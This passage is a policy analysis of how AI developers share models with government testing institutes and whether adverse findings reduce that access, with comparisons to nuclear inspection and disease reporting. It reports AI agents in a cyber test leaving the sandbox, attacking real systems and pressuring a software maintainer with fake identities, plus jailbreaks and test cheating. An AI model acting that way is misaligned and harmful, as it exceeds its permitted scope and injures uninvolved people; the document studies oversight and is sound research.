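Companies can also share little about their internal test results. OpenAI once assured METR, a non-profit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict its own. That was better than no information, but METR could not check it. Full internal reports would let outsiders see whether a low score reflected a weak model or a weak test.

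A company can be generous on one term of access without giving anything up if it is strict on another. For example, it might hand over a thousand pages of documents but allow only five days for testing, which would leave the institute no time to read them.

### Whether the institute may publish

Suppose an institute tests ten models and reaches an adverse finding on four, and the developers block publication of three of those four. The public then sees one adverse finding in seven published results, or 14%, when the true rate is 40%. The institute can still brief ministers, so the government keeps the information, but outsiders can no longer learn from the published record how models do in general. A developer that can veto publication may also be able to veto a declaration.

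Some company control over publication is reasonable. A report that describes a way around a model's filters should wait until the company has fixed them. Brundage and colleagues would give companies a structured chance to correct factual errors, with protection against undue influence on the conclusions. In practice, how reasonable the control is depends on whether the delay has an end date and who decides on the final wording.

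### What the White House framework reportedly covers

On 4 August 2026, White House staff went through the unpublished testing framework with AI companies. People briefed on the meetings told Axios' *Scoop* that the framework covers only closed models, whose developers keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to themselves. A covered model must also have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but neither term has a clear definition. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) gives a similar account from three people familiar with the policy, who said it would focus on top-tier American products.

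The vague definition lets a company decide, perhaps sincerely, that its model isn't covered. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests that officials could keep their tests classified but publish a simple screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. The exemption for open models matters most before release. After release, an institute can download the model without anyone's permission, but the developer can no longer recall the copies.

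Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release, according to Axios. There is a good argument for this, since a model may change a lot in its last weeks and early testers may assess a version the public never gets. With a late submission, the government can use the 30-day review to assess the product that is about to go on sale.

A review just before release tells the government much less about a model that the company has already used internally for months. By then, staff may have run it with weaker safeguards and let it write code for its successor, and the review can't undo this. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm even if no outsider ever uses it. They want auditors to examine internal use, the allocation of computing power and governance records, and to interview staff. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organisation,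 has also called for greater visibility into internal deployments, saying that voluntary company reports have proved insufficient.

A company that submits a model late under this framework is doing what officials asked, so its timing is not evidence of avoidance. The framework could also reduce British access. It was unclear in October whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. If it does, AISI could lose access to a model that the developer was willing to share.

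### Two weeks with a model, or six months of records

Suppose a company starts using a model internally in January and plans to release it in July. In June, an institute gets the release candidate for two weeks with the safeguards off. The model completes 24 of the institute's 40 research tasks, such as making training code run faster, for a success rate of 60%, give or take about 15 percentage points. The institute has already timed human experts on the same tasks and estimates that the model makes such work five times as fast.

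This result does not show how much faster the company's research has become, because that also depends on how much of the research consists of such tasks. If they take up a share *f* of all research time and the model makes them *s* times as fast, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

With s = 5, the result depends heavily on f:

| Share of research time (f) | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
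| 20% | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 1.7 times |
| 90% | 3.6 times |

The same test result could come from a company where AI is a handy tool or from one where research has more than tripled in speed. The formula is simple, since it assumes that people do their tasks one after another and don't change what they work on. The institute can estimate s from a two-week test, but it needs the company's records for f.

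Task-completion records list the jobs that staff gave to AI agents, how many the agents finished alone and how often a person stepped in. Six months of these records would show a trend in real work, which the 40 test tasks can't. OpenAI has published figures of this kind. But the records can mislead, because staff choose which jobs to hand over. The success rate may rise simply because staff have learned which jobs the agents do badly. The institute would also need to know how much work people kept for themselves.

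Records of computing use would show what share of experiments the agents started. A rise from 5% in January to 40% in June would mean that agents had become central to the work, although a person might still have designed every experiment they launched. The same records would show whether researchers spend their time waiting for computers. If they do, faster coding speeds up the research overall by less than the formula suggests.

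In a staff trial, the company randomly chooses which tasks its researchers do with the model and which they do without it, then compares the times. Only this third source separates the AI's contribution from the effects of a larger budget or better staff. But a trial has to use tasks that take a few hours or days, while a research programme lasts months.

With all three, an institute could estimate whether AI does most of the company's research work and how much it has sped up progress. The two-week test alone supports neither estimate. The developer could have given the institute full access to the model, with no filters, full reasoning, unlimited queries and freedom to publish, and still have withheld most of the evidence relevant to these estimates.

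### Good reasons to limit access

Developers do have things to protect. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) used workshops and consultations with 39 experts to set out what could go wrong when outsiders test closed models. They wrote their study, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, with support from Google. It left out government regulators, but an institute's staff would need many of the same kinds of access.

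They distinguish seven:

- sending requests to the model;
- reading its internals;
- changing its internals;
- seeing its configuration, such as the standing instructions it works under;
- seeing data from its training and testing;
- using the tools and software around it;
- reaching the computers it runs on.

They rate reading a model's internals as a high theft risk, because someone who can read the weights may be able to copy them. They consider permission to change the internals the most dangerous kind of access overall, since an intruder could remove safety controls or plant a backdoor. Even sending the model queries carries a medium risk of theft, because a rival can collect the answers and train an imitation on them.

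Leaks can also happen without espionage. In February 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers access to its LLaMA model, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on a public file-sharing network. Another reason test results are sensitive is that they can give an attacker a list of the model's known weaknesses.

Staff time is a more ordinary constraint. Charnock and colleagues note that setting up secure arrangements for testers takes experienced people, whom companies may not be able to spare. Longer tests need more supervision and may delay a release. A developer that offers ten days of testing without access to the weights may therefore be acting in good faith.

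However, security does not always require less access. Hurel and colleagues propose controls for each risk. To guard against theft, they propose screening testers, logging every session and using working environments from which nobody can export data. To keep access from outlasting the test, they propose credentials that expire automatically.

None of their seven categories quite fits the records that matter for AI research automation, which concern how a company's own staff work. Those records may reveal what the company plans to build next, so it has good reason to guard them. It could still let vetted officials read them in a supervised room on its premises, an arrangement that Charnock and colleagues say other industries use routinely.

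### Telling caution from avoidance

A single short or restricted test can't prove that a company is cooperating less, because it could have too many innocent explanations. An institute would have to look at how the company's terms vary across tests.

A cut in access soon after an adverse finding, with no security incident or schedule change in between, is a possible warning sign but weak evidence by itself. If the finding was a new way to break the safeguards, the company has good reason to be more careful about who learns of the next one.

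The evidence that an adverse finding led a developer to reduce access is stronger if the government institute loses more access than other testers. Suppose a developer used to give an institute and two private evaluators 15 working days each. After an adverse finding, the institute gets 5 days and the others get 12. A tighter release schedule might explain the three days that everyone lost, but not the other seven that the institute lost. Fear of leaks doesn't explain those seven either if the private evaluators' security is no better. The difference could be that the private evaluators' findings are less likely to lead to a restriction.

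Limits that vary with the subject of a test are also suspicious. The risk of theft depends far more on the kind of access than on the subject. A company that allows thousands of requests about hacking but very few about AI research can't easily justify the difference by the risk of someone copying its model.

An institute can also test a company's stated reason by offering to remove it. If the company says it fears a leak, the institute can offer to work on the company's premises and machines, with screened staff and logged sessions. A cautious company should accept some version of this or name the control that is missing, while one that wants to avoid the finding is more likely to raise a new objection. I expect the same difference when the original reason lapses. If a company limited access because its engineers were busy with a launch, the limit should end after the launch.

 

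To apply these checks, institutes would need to record the same details for every test: the model version and test dates, the state of the safeguards, the query limit, the help they received, their right to publish, and the company's reason for each limit. Even then, they would have only a handful of developers and a few models a year to compare. A company that knew about the checks could also evade them by cutting access for every tester at once, although it would then lose the private evaluators' help too.

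## What developers did after adverse findings, 2024 to 2026

Events since 2024 allow a rough check of whether adverse findings lead developers to share less. Most of the cases involve Anthropic or OpenAI, and in several a government intervened at about the same time, which makes it hard to say why the company acted as it did.

### Slow access in 2024

The British institute had trouble getting unreleased models before it had published any test results. In February 2024, the Financial Times reported that companies which had promised access at Bletchley Park wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if they revealed a risk. In April, Politico reported that most leading developers had still not let the institute test a model before release, though Google DeepMind was a partial exception.

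Companies were evidently thinking about the consequences of a bad result from the start, but they were not reacting to one, because AISI did not release its first test results until 20 May 2024. The delay also has more ordinary explanations, since the institute was a few months old and companies had little basis for judging its security or methods.

Access grew over the next two years while unfavourable findings accumulated. In November and December 2024, AISI and its American counterpart published results from joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In February 2026, AISI described an automated method for breaking the safeguards of the best-defended systems. In April, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5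 soon became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks.

Both companies kept supplying models. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that on 8 July the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that AISI was getting recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment. Later that month AISI's testers were working with Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, newer models from the two companies they had reported on in the spring. The testers could switch off the filters that normally block hacking requests.

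None of the spring findings led to a restriction in Britain, so they provide little evidence of how developers behave when a finding harms them. AISI's result on Mythos also matched what Anthropic was already saying about the model.

### The export controls of June 2026

In June the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a finding by a private company. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos has fewer and goes only to approved organisations for defensive security work. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* reports that days after Fable's release, researchers at Amazon bypassed its safeguards and used it to search for software flaws and produce code that exploits them.

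On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using either model. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Late in the month the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. On 30 June it lifted most of the remaining controls.

Anthropic disputed how much the bypass mattered, arguing that most of its models could have found the same flaw. It still offered the government earlier access to models that could affect national security, and promised to share what it learned about jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards.

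Withholding early access would have done little to protect the company, because Amazon's researchers had needed only a product already on sale. An objection raised before release also does a company less harm than one raised after customers depend on the model. Once the government had shown it would act on an outsider's finding, early testing became a way to settle such objections in private.

Anthropic also needed the controls to end, and closer cooperation was part of the settlement. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes further motives. The company relied on federal contracts and was preparing to go public, which would be harder if investors thought the government might switch off its products again. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had designated it a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its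 models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Any of these motives could explain Anthropic's offer of closer cooperation.

An offer of access is also weaker evidence than actual access. Anthropic seems to have honored at least part of its offer, since American testers reportedly received its next Mythos model in September. In return, it also asked the government to put the rules into regulation and apply them equally to its competitors.

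### AISI's July tests

On 28 July 2026 AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AI agents working on a hacking exercise had gone beyond the simulated network and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

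The exercise compared seven models across two simulated networks. The counts below combine figures from AISI's *Incident Report* (4 August) and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
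| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. Most of the 19 actions came from one long sequence by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they are not 19 independent events.

The report was embarrassing for AISI as well as for the developers, because AISI partly blamed its own test setup. Its testers had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters, and they had no system for monitoring runs in real time. In some runs, a badly configured task led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the exercise. That does not fully explain the behaviour, because agents also went beyond the exercise in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

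Anthropic responded cooperatively in public, saying it looked forward to "partnering with the UK AISI to learn more about this incident", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Five days before AISI's report, the company had disclosed three incidents of its own in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during a security test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth on 9 September, and the company said it planned to analyse the AISI transcripts too. OpenAI had disclosed a separate breach on 21 July. AISI's report made the problem look worse, but the companies had already made it public.

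### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting AISI test it first. This was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which drew on a Financial Times report. Similar American organisations did get access. Anthropic gave ITPro no explanation. A British government spokesperson responded that AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

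British officials saw the decision as part of a shift toward protectionism among American companies. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described fears in Britain that only the US government would end up reviewing the most advanced models.

Politico gave a fuller explanation on 24 September, reporting that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until the US government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg. A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models, and that this was the administration's policy for every new frontier model.

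*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request covered three models released on 22 September: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI had apparently given AISI its top model a few weeks earlier, so the request from its own government interrupted access that the company had been willing to provide.

The administration then changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give AISI early access, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 more than three weeks before the first report.

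### Why the order of events does not show retaliation

One could reasonably suspect that Anthropic withheld a model from AISI because of adverse findings. AISI published an embarrassing report on 4 August, and four weeks later Anthropic released its next Mythos model without showing it to AISI. Anthropic's model was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's for the other two, yet OpenAI continued sharing its models with AISI.

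The timing is weak evidence that a finding led a company to withhold a model, because AISI published unfavourable reports so often. AISI reported cheating in all its cyber evaluations on 21 July and the test incident on 4 August. It published further reports of bad behaviour or dangerous ability in leading models on 28 September, 23 October and 1 December. The longest gap between consecutive reports was 55 days, so a company that withheld a model at any point in those months, for any reason, would have done so within eight weeks of a bad finding.

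The White House request explains more, and there is direct evidence for it. A named office made the request, and officials in both countries spoke about it. Anthropic said in its announcement, as quoted by Stan, that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was coordinating with the government to widen access. This excluded AISI, along with every other foreign body. Anthropic also had more reason than OpenAI to respect American wishes about foreign access, because it had lost two products to export controls in June.

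A weakness of this explanation is that the policy, if it already covered every new frontier model at the start of September, should also have kept GPT-6 Astra from AISI. American testers may have finished with that model first, or officials may have been stricter about Mythos 5.1 because it had relaxed safeguards. The request may also have reached the companies only after 1 September. AISI had been testing Mythos 5 in July, so the limits on foreign access at that time evidently allowed the institute access. The published accounts do not show which of these possibilities is correct.

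Anthropic may also have doubted that AISI could test the model safely. After discovering the July incident, AISI had stopped the evaluations and cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models, and on 1 October it was still describing unfinished security work. A developer asked to hand over a Mythos model with its filters off might have wanted to wait until that work was done. Anthropic would then have been reacting to the incident, but out of fear of another accident rather than another finding. AISI did manage to test GPT-6 Astra in the same period, which weakens this explanation too.

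Later events suggest that Anthropic was not trying to punish or avoid the institute. On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of the July incident. AISI (2026) treated alignment failures, in which a model does not act as its makers intend or respect the limits they set, as one contributing cause. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that the institute worked closely with Anthropic and that a small group of researchers on each side could read the full transcripts.

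The AISI researchers replayed the incident in simulation, adding information to the model's notes indicating that its target was a real person unconnected with the exercise. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even though it usually acknowledged when asked directly that the attack would cause real harm. When the notes also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples. These results were worse for Anthropic than the August report because a badly configured task could no longer explain the behaviour.

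By itself, help with an investigation is modest evidence of openness. AISI already held the transcripts and had told the public about them, so Anthropic could not have suppressed the finding and had an interest in shaping how people understood it. Access to new models is stronger evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues also tested Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, with full access to the models' written reasoning and the cyber filters turned off. They found that Mythos 5.1, like five of the other six models in that experiment, often attacked in situations where it said that doing so would harm real people. If Anthropic did withhold Mythos 5.1 to prevent such a finding, it stopped within a few months.

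One check for telling caution from avoidance was whether a limit ends when its stated reason does. This limit apparently did, since AISI had both Claude models within weeks of the White House's reversal, if not before. On the evidence so far, the American government's wish to go first is the most likely cause of the withholding, and retaliation is possible but unsupported.

Even proof of retaliation would only show a company avoiding bad publicity. It would not quite confirm the argument about restrictions, because AISI's August report did not lead to a restriction. The episode does show a different weakness in voluntary testing. An institute that depends on foreign developers also needs their government's consent, so it can lose access even when the companies are willing.

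### AISI's autumn findings on OpenAI's models

OpenAI is a useful comparison because it kept sharing models through a run of adverse findings. In early August, AISI reported the two unsanctioned actions by GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI then let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release. On 28 September, AISI published its finding that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on outside software more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

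AISI then reported a more serious finding in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December. Zero Energy is the institute's hardest simulated company network. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it without human help in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs, the quickest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

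After at least two unfavourable reports in four months, OpenAI was still giving AISI a form of access that ordinary customers don't have. The result doesn't show that a member of the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a real company, because AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models a head start.

OpenAI had little to gain by hiding this ability. In August it had told the public about a "potential shift in capabilities" and explained when it would rate a model's hacking ability as Critical. Under OpenAI's rules, a model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human intervention. AISI said its December result supported the Critical rating that OpenAI had given both models.

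In the first official response, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI has yet to make its next decisions about access, so the December finding is only evidence about a company's willingness to give access before an adverse finding, not after one. AISI expects to test other developers' models, but it is not yet clear whether those companies will agree as readily as OpenAI did, now that they know what a result on this network can look like.

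### Chinese models that anyone can download

An institute can test open models without the developer's permission. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three such models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, the most secure of the three complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Commerce Secretary Lutnick cited the evaluation as a reason not to rely on foreign AI.

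DeepSeek could not withdraw the models, because copies were already in circulation. It could have kept later models closed but continued to publish their weights. In July 2026 AISI reported on the open models DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, and found that their hacking skills were similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and found it behind the leading closed American models.

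Once a developer publishes a model's weights, testers have white-box access for as long as they like. To avoid this, the developer would have to stop publishing weights, and would lose the users who chose its models to run on their own computers. A closed developer would lose much less by refusing a pre-release test.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of consent. An American agency that finds faults in a Chinese product also helps American competitors, so DeepSeek had no working relationship with CAISI to protect and little reason to expect a sympathetic evaluation. DeepSeek's decision to keep publishing weights probably depended more on its business strategy than on CAISI's findings.

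### The cases together

| Case | Finding | Consequence | Access afterwards | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024, several developers | None published | None | Slow, then growing by the end of the year | New institute, uncertain terms |
| Spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI | AISI: Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 complete simulated attacks | No British restriction | AISI receives Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Findings cost the companies little |
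| June 2026, Anthropic | Amazon researchers: a way around Fable 5's safeguards | Export controls for 18 days | Anthropic offers the US government more | Need to end the controls, share sale, federal contracts |
| August 2026, Anthropic | AISI: 17 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 | No restriction | Mythos 5.1 withheld before release, tested later | White House request, doubts about AISI's security |
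| August 2026, OpenAI | AISI: two unsanctioned actions by GPT-5.6 Sol | No restriction | AISI tests GPT-6 Astra before release | Milder finding |
| September 2026, OpenAI | AISI: more unsanctioned attacks by GPT-6 Astra in simulations | No restriction | AISI tests GPT-6.2 Astra with safeguards off | OpenAI had already disclosed related dangers |
| December 2026, OpenAI | AISI: two models break into its hardest network | Official advice to organisations | Too early to tell | None yet |
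| 2025 to 2026, Chinese developers | CAISI: weak safeguards in DeepSeek's models | Public warning | Later models still downloadable | Business strategy, no consent needed |

In four instances, an institute reported adverse findings and the same company then supplied a newer model, with no sign that it had cut access because of the report. Anthropic did so once, after the spring, and OpenAI three times. These instances show that an adverse finding doesn't always drive a developer away, but they are too few to exclude a substantial effect. If developers cut access after a quarter of all adverse findings, and each decision were independent, there would still be a 32% chance of four in a row without a cut. If they cut access after half, the chance would be 6%. The evidence is weaker than these percentages suggest because the decisions were not independent. Two companies made all of them, and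 both were dealing with the same institute.

The count also records only whether AISI got access to a model. None of the published accounts gives enough detail to compare the length of tests, the number of queries or the help from company staff before and after a finding. If Anthropic or OpenAI had shortened a test by a week in the autumn, the table would not show it.

The more serious gap is that no AI developer has yet had to decide whether to admit an institute again after the institute's own finding took a product off the market. The June restriction came from a finding by Amazon, and none of AISI's findings led to a restriction. The developers who kept cooperating had therefore seen that a bad result from the institute would bring them some embarrassment and a round of press coverage.

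## Nuclear inspection and disease reporting: when bad news brought penalties

States have had to decide whether to keep admitting inspectors whose findings have brought penalties or soon might. No AI developer has yet faced that decision. Nuclear inspection and outbreak reporting both depend on governments sharing information that other governments may use against them. The nuclear cases show how much access a government can withdraw. The disease cases are less dramatic but have better statistics.

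### How nuclear inspectors get in

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material into weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), every member except the five recognised nuclear powers must sign a safeguards agreement with the agency. Each country declares its nuclear material and describes its plants, and inspectors check these declarations against their own measurements, samples and camera footage. If the two do not match, the agency's 35-member Board of Governors can find the country in non-compliance and refer it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

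These formal rights are much stronger than anything AISI or CAISI has, but inspectors still need the country to issue visas, open doors and leave the cameras running. A country can also object to individual inspectors, as Iran did in August 2025 after two inspectors took pages describing the inside of its Fordow enrichment plant back to Vienna. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the pages contained nothing that compromised the plant's security, and the agency had returned them and told Iran about the mistake eleven weeks before the objection. A member can also leave the treaty on three months' notice.

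### North Korea, 1993

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not admit inspectors under a full safeguards agreement until 1992. It told them that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Their samples suggested several occasions, so the country might have had more plutonium than it declared. Inspectors asked to see two sites that appeared to hold waste from the separation process, which can show how much fuel a plant has treated and when. North Korea refused, saying the buildings were military, according to a United Nations history of the dispute.

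The agency tried a milder approach first. It proposed an informal visit by officials, which it considered "less dramatic than a special inspection", as the IAEA later explained. A special inspection is one outside the routine schedule, and the agency had never demanded one at an undeclared site. North Korean officials replied that taking samples on an informal visit would not be normal, and a mission to Pyongyang on 20–22 January 1993 did not settle the matter. The dispute then moved quickly:

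- In February, Director General Hans Blix demanded a special inspection, and North Korea rejected it.
- On 25 February, the Board endorsed his demand.
- On 12 March, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty.
- On 1 April, the Board found it in non-compliance and referred it to the Security Council.
- On 11 May, the Council called on it to comply, with China and Pakistan abstaining.
- On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea suspended it after talks with the United States.

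North Korea announced its withdrawal 20 days before the formal finding. It was responding to the discrepancy, the demand for access and whatever it expected to follow, so a promise to withhold sanctions until the Board had ruled might not have prevented the withdrawal. However, its notice objected not only to the inspectors' demand but also to a large American and South Korean military exercise that month.

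Inspectors did not get into the North Korean waste sites. The country allowed only limited inspections afterwards, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, so the agency could not establish how much plutonium the country had made before 1992. In 1994 North Korea also unloaded its reactor's fuel in a way that destroyed much of the remaining evidence.

The Security Council imposed no sanctions on North Korea over the refusal, and in October 1994 the United States promised it two power reactors and fuel oil in return for a freeze on its existing plants. The loss from a visible refusal (S in the access inequality) was therefore small in those years, and refusing may even have brought a reward. North Korea expelled the remaining inspectors at the end of 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

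### Iran's cameras, 2022

Under a 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted more monitoring than its safeguards agreement required, and other countries lifted sanctions in exchange. The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran stopped carrying out its commitments in February 2021 but let many of the extra cameras keep recording, on the terms that Iran would keep the footage until the parties revived the deal.

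On 30 May 2022 the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, reported that Iran had not credibly explained undeclared uranium at three locations, according to the Arms Control Association. On 8 June the Board voted to censure Iran, with 30 of its 35 members in favour and only Russia and China against. Earlier that day Iran had announced that it was disconnecting some cameras, according to Dawn's *Iran’s removal of cameras may deal ‘fatal blow’ to nuclear talks*. Like North Korea, Iran acted before the formal decision.

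Iran removed 27 cameras that had been installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. About 40 others stayed because they were covered by its safeguards agreement, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*. Iran thus cut the extra monitoring it had accepted and kept what its basic agreement required. AISI and CAISI have only the extra kind of access, which developers grant voluntarily.

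The lost cameras had monitored workshops in places such as Natanz, Isfahan and Tehran, where Iran made and assembled parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium (Grossi listed the sites at a press conference transcribed in The Iran Primer's *JCPOA Faces "Fatal Blow"*). Inspectors could still measure the uranium at declared plants, but they could no longer track how many centrifuges Iran was building. That matters because a country could install uncounted centrifuges at a secret site.

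The agency lost little on the day, since it had not been seeing the footage. The lasting damage came from the gap in the recordings, because the agency had hoped to use them later to check Iran's figures, as the IAEA (2022) explained that June. Three years later, the IAEA (2025) reported that it had lost track of Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, key centrifuge parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and could not restore that knowledge. An AI institute that missed six months of a company's internal records could be in a similar position if the company had not kept them.

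The timing makes the censure a likely cause of the cameras' removal, but Iran also had a bargaining motive. Talks on reviving the deal had stalled that spring, and removing the cameras put pressure on the other side.

### Iran's suspension of cooperation, 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board went further and found Iran in non-compliance, adding that the agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day. The United States joined the attacks, which lasted until 24 June. The agency stopped its inspections for safety reasons, with Iran's agreement, and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation.

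From 13 June the agency received no accounting reports on Iran's nuclear material and had no access to any safeguarded site except the Bushehr power plant, which it inspected twice in late August. It followed the rest through satellite images and public sources. The greatest concern was Iran's highly enriched uranium, which the agency aims to check every month but, by 3 September, had not checked for more than two and a half months. The stock included 441 kilograms enriched to 60%, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. That would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, by the agency's rule of thumb.

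In August, Iran offered to consider inspections of undamaged sites case by case, at the agency's request. For damaged sites, it proposed to send a report within a month of a new agreement and then negotiate access. The agency replied that its existing agreement remained in force and that Iran could not suspend it. The agency was probably right about the law, but its inspectors still could not get in.

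The strikes make it impossible to say how Iran would have responded to the finding alone. A country that has just lost several plants to bombing has other reasons to keep foreign inspectors out, including fear that a precise report on its surviving uranium would help the next attack. But Iranian officials called the Board's resolution a pretext for the war, according to L'Orient Today's *Iran officially suspends cooperation with IAEA*. A government that believes this will regard the next inspection report as a military risk, whether or not the belief is correct.

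North Korea and Iran are also extreme cases. Most countries with safeguards agreements never receive a finding of non-compliance, and some that did became more open. Romania asked for a special inspection in 1992, after its communist government had fallen, and revealed that the old regime had secretly separated plutonium. Libya gave up its weapons programme in December 2003 and let inspectors examine it. The Board reported both countries to the Security Council, but neither suffered for it. Both had already decided to abandon the activity, so they had little to lose from inspection.

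### What a country can lose by reporting an outbreak

A government that reports an infectious disease may get help from abroad, but its neighbours may close their borders to its goods and people. Governments have tried to manage this conflict through international agreements since a conference on cholera in 1851. *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* (2026) describes a traditional bargain in which countries would report disease early and others would limit the harm their precautions did to trade. Under the current International Health Regulations, most countries have agreed to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about a potentially serious event within 24 hours of identifying it.

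Catherine Worsnop (2017) argues in *Provoking Barriers* that countries have reason to conceal outbreaks because other governments can't credibly promise to refrain from excessive measures once they are reported. Each government answers to its own frightened public. An AI institute has a similar difficulty. Its staff may sincerely promise a measured response to a bad finding, but they don't control what ministers do with it.

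Peru reported a cholera epidemic in early 1991, South America's first in about a century, and counted more than 300,000 cases that year. Other countries banned its fish and other foods, and tourists stayed away. An often-quoted WHO estimate puts the loss to trade and tourism at about $770 million. That figure overstates the penalty for reporting, because many travellers would have avoided an epidemic of this size without any official announcement. Still, the epidemic was one of three episodes that led governments to start revising the health regulations in 1995, according to the briefing note *Outbreak-Related Travel Restrictions*.

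South Africa's experience thirty years later shows the effect of reporting more clearly. Its scientists identified a new variant of the COVID-19 virus and reported it to the WHO on 24 November 2021. The WHO named it Omicron two days later. By then Britain had suspended flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours, and on 29 November the United States barred most travellers from eight southern African countries. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for its skill in genetic sequencing. Dutch scientists soon found Omicron in samples taken in the Netherlands on 19 and 23 November, so the variant had reached Europe before South Africa reported it. Britain and the United States lifted the bans by the end of December. The loss from the bans is hard to estimate reliably because the pandemic had already cut travel to South Africa by well over half.

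Several of the eight countries on the American list had reported no cases of the variant. Laxminarayan and Malani (2006), in *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*, call such measures "preemptive sanctions" because they are triggered by fear of an outbreak rather than a confirmed report. These sanctions are unfair to countries with no outbreak, but they also reduce what a country gains by not reporting one. In the access inequality, they raise q, the chance of a restriction without a test.

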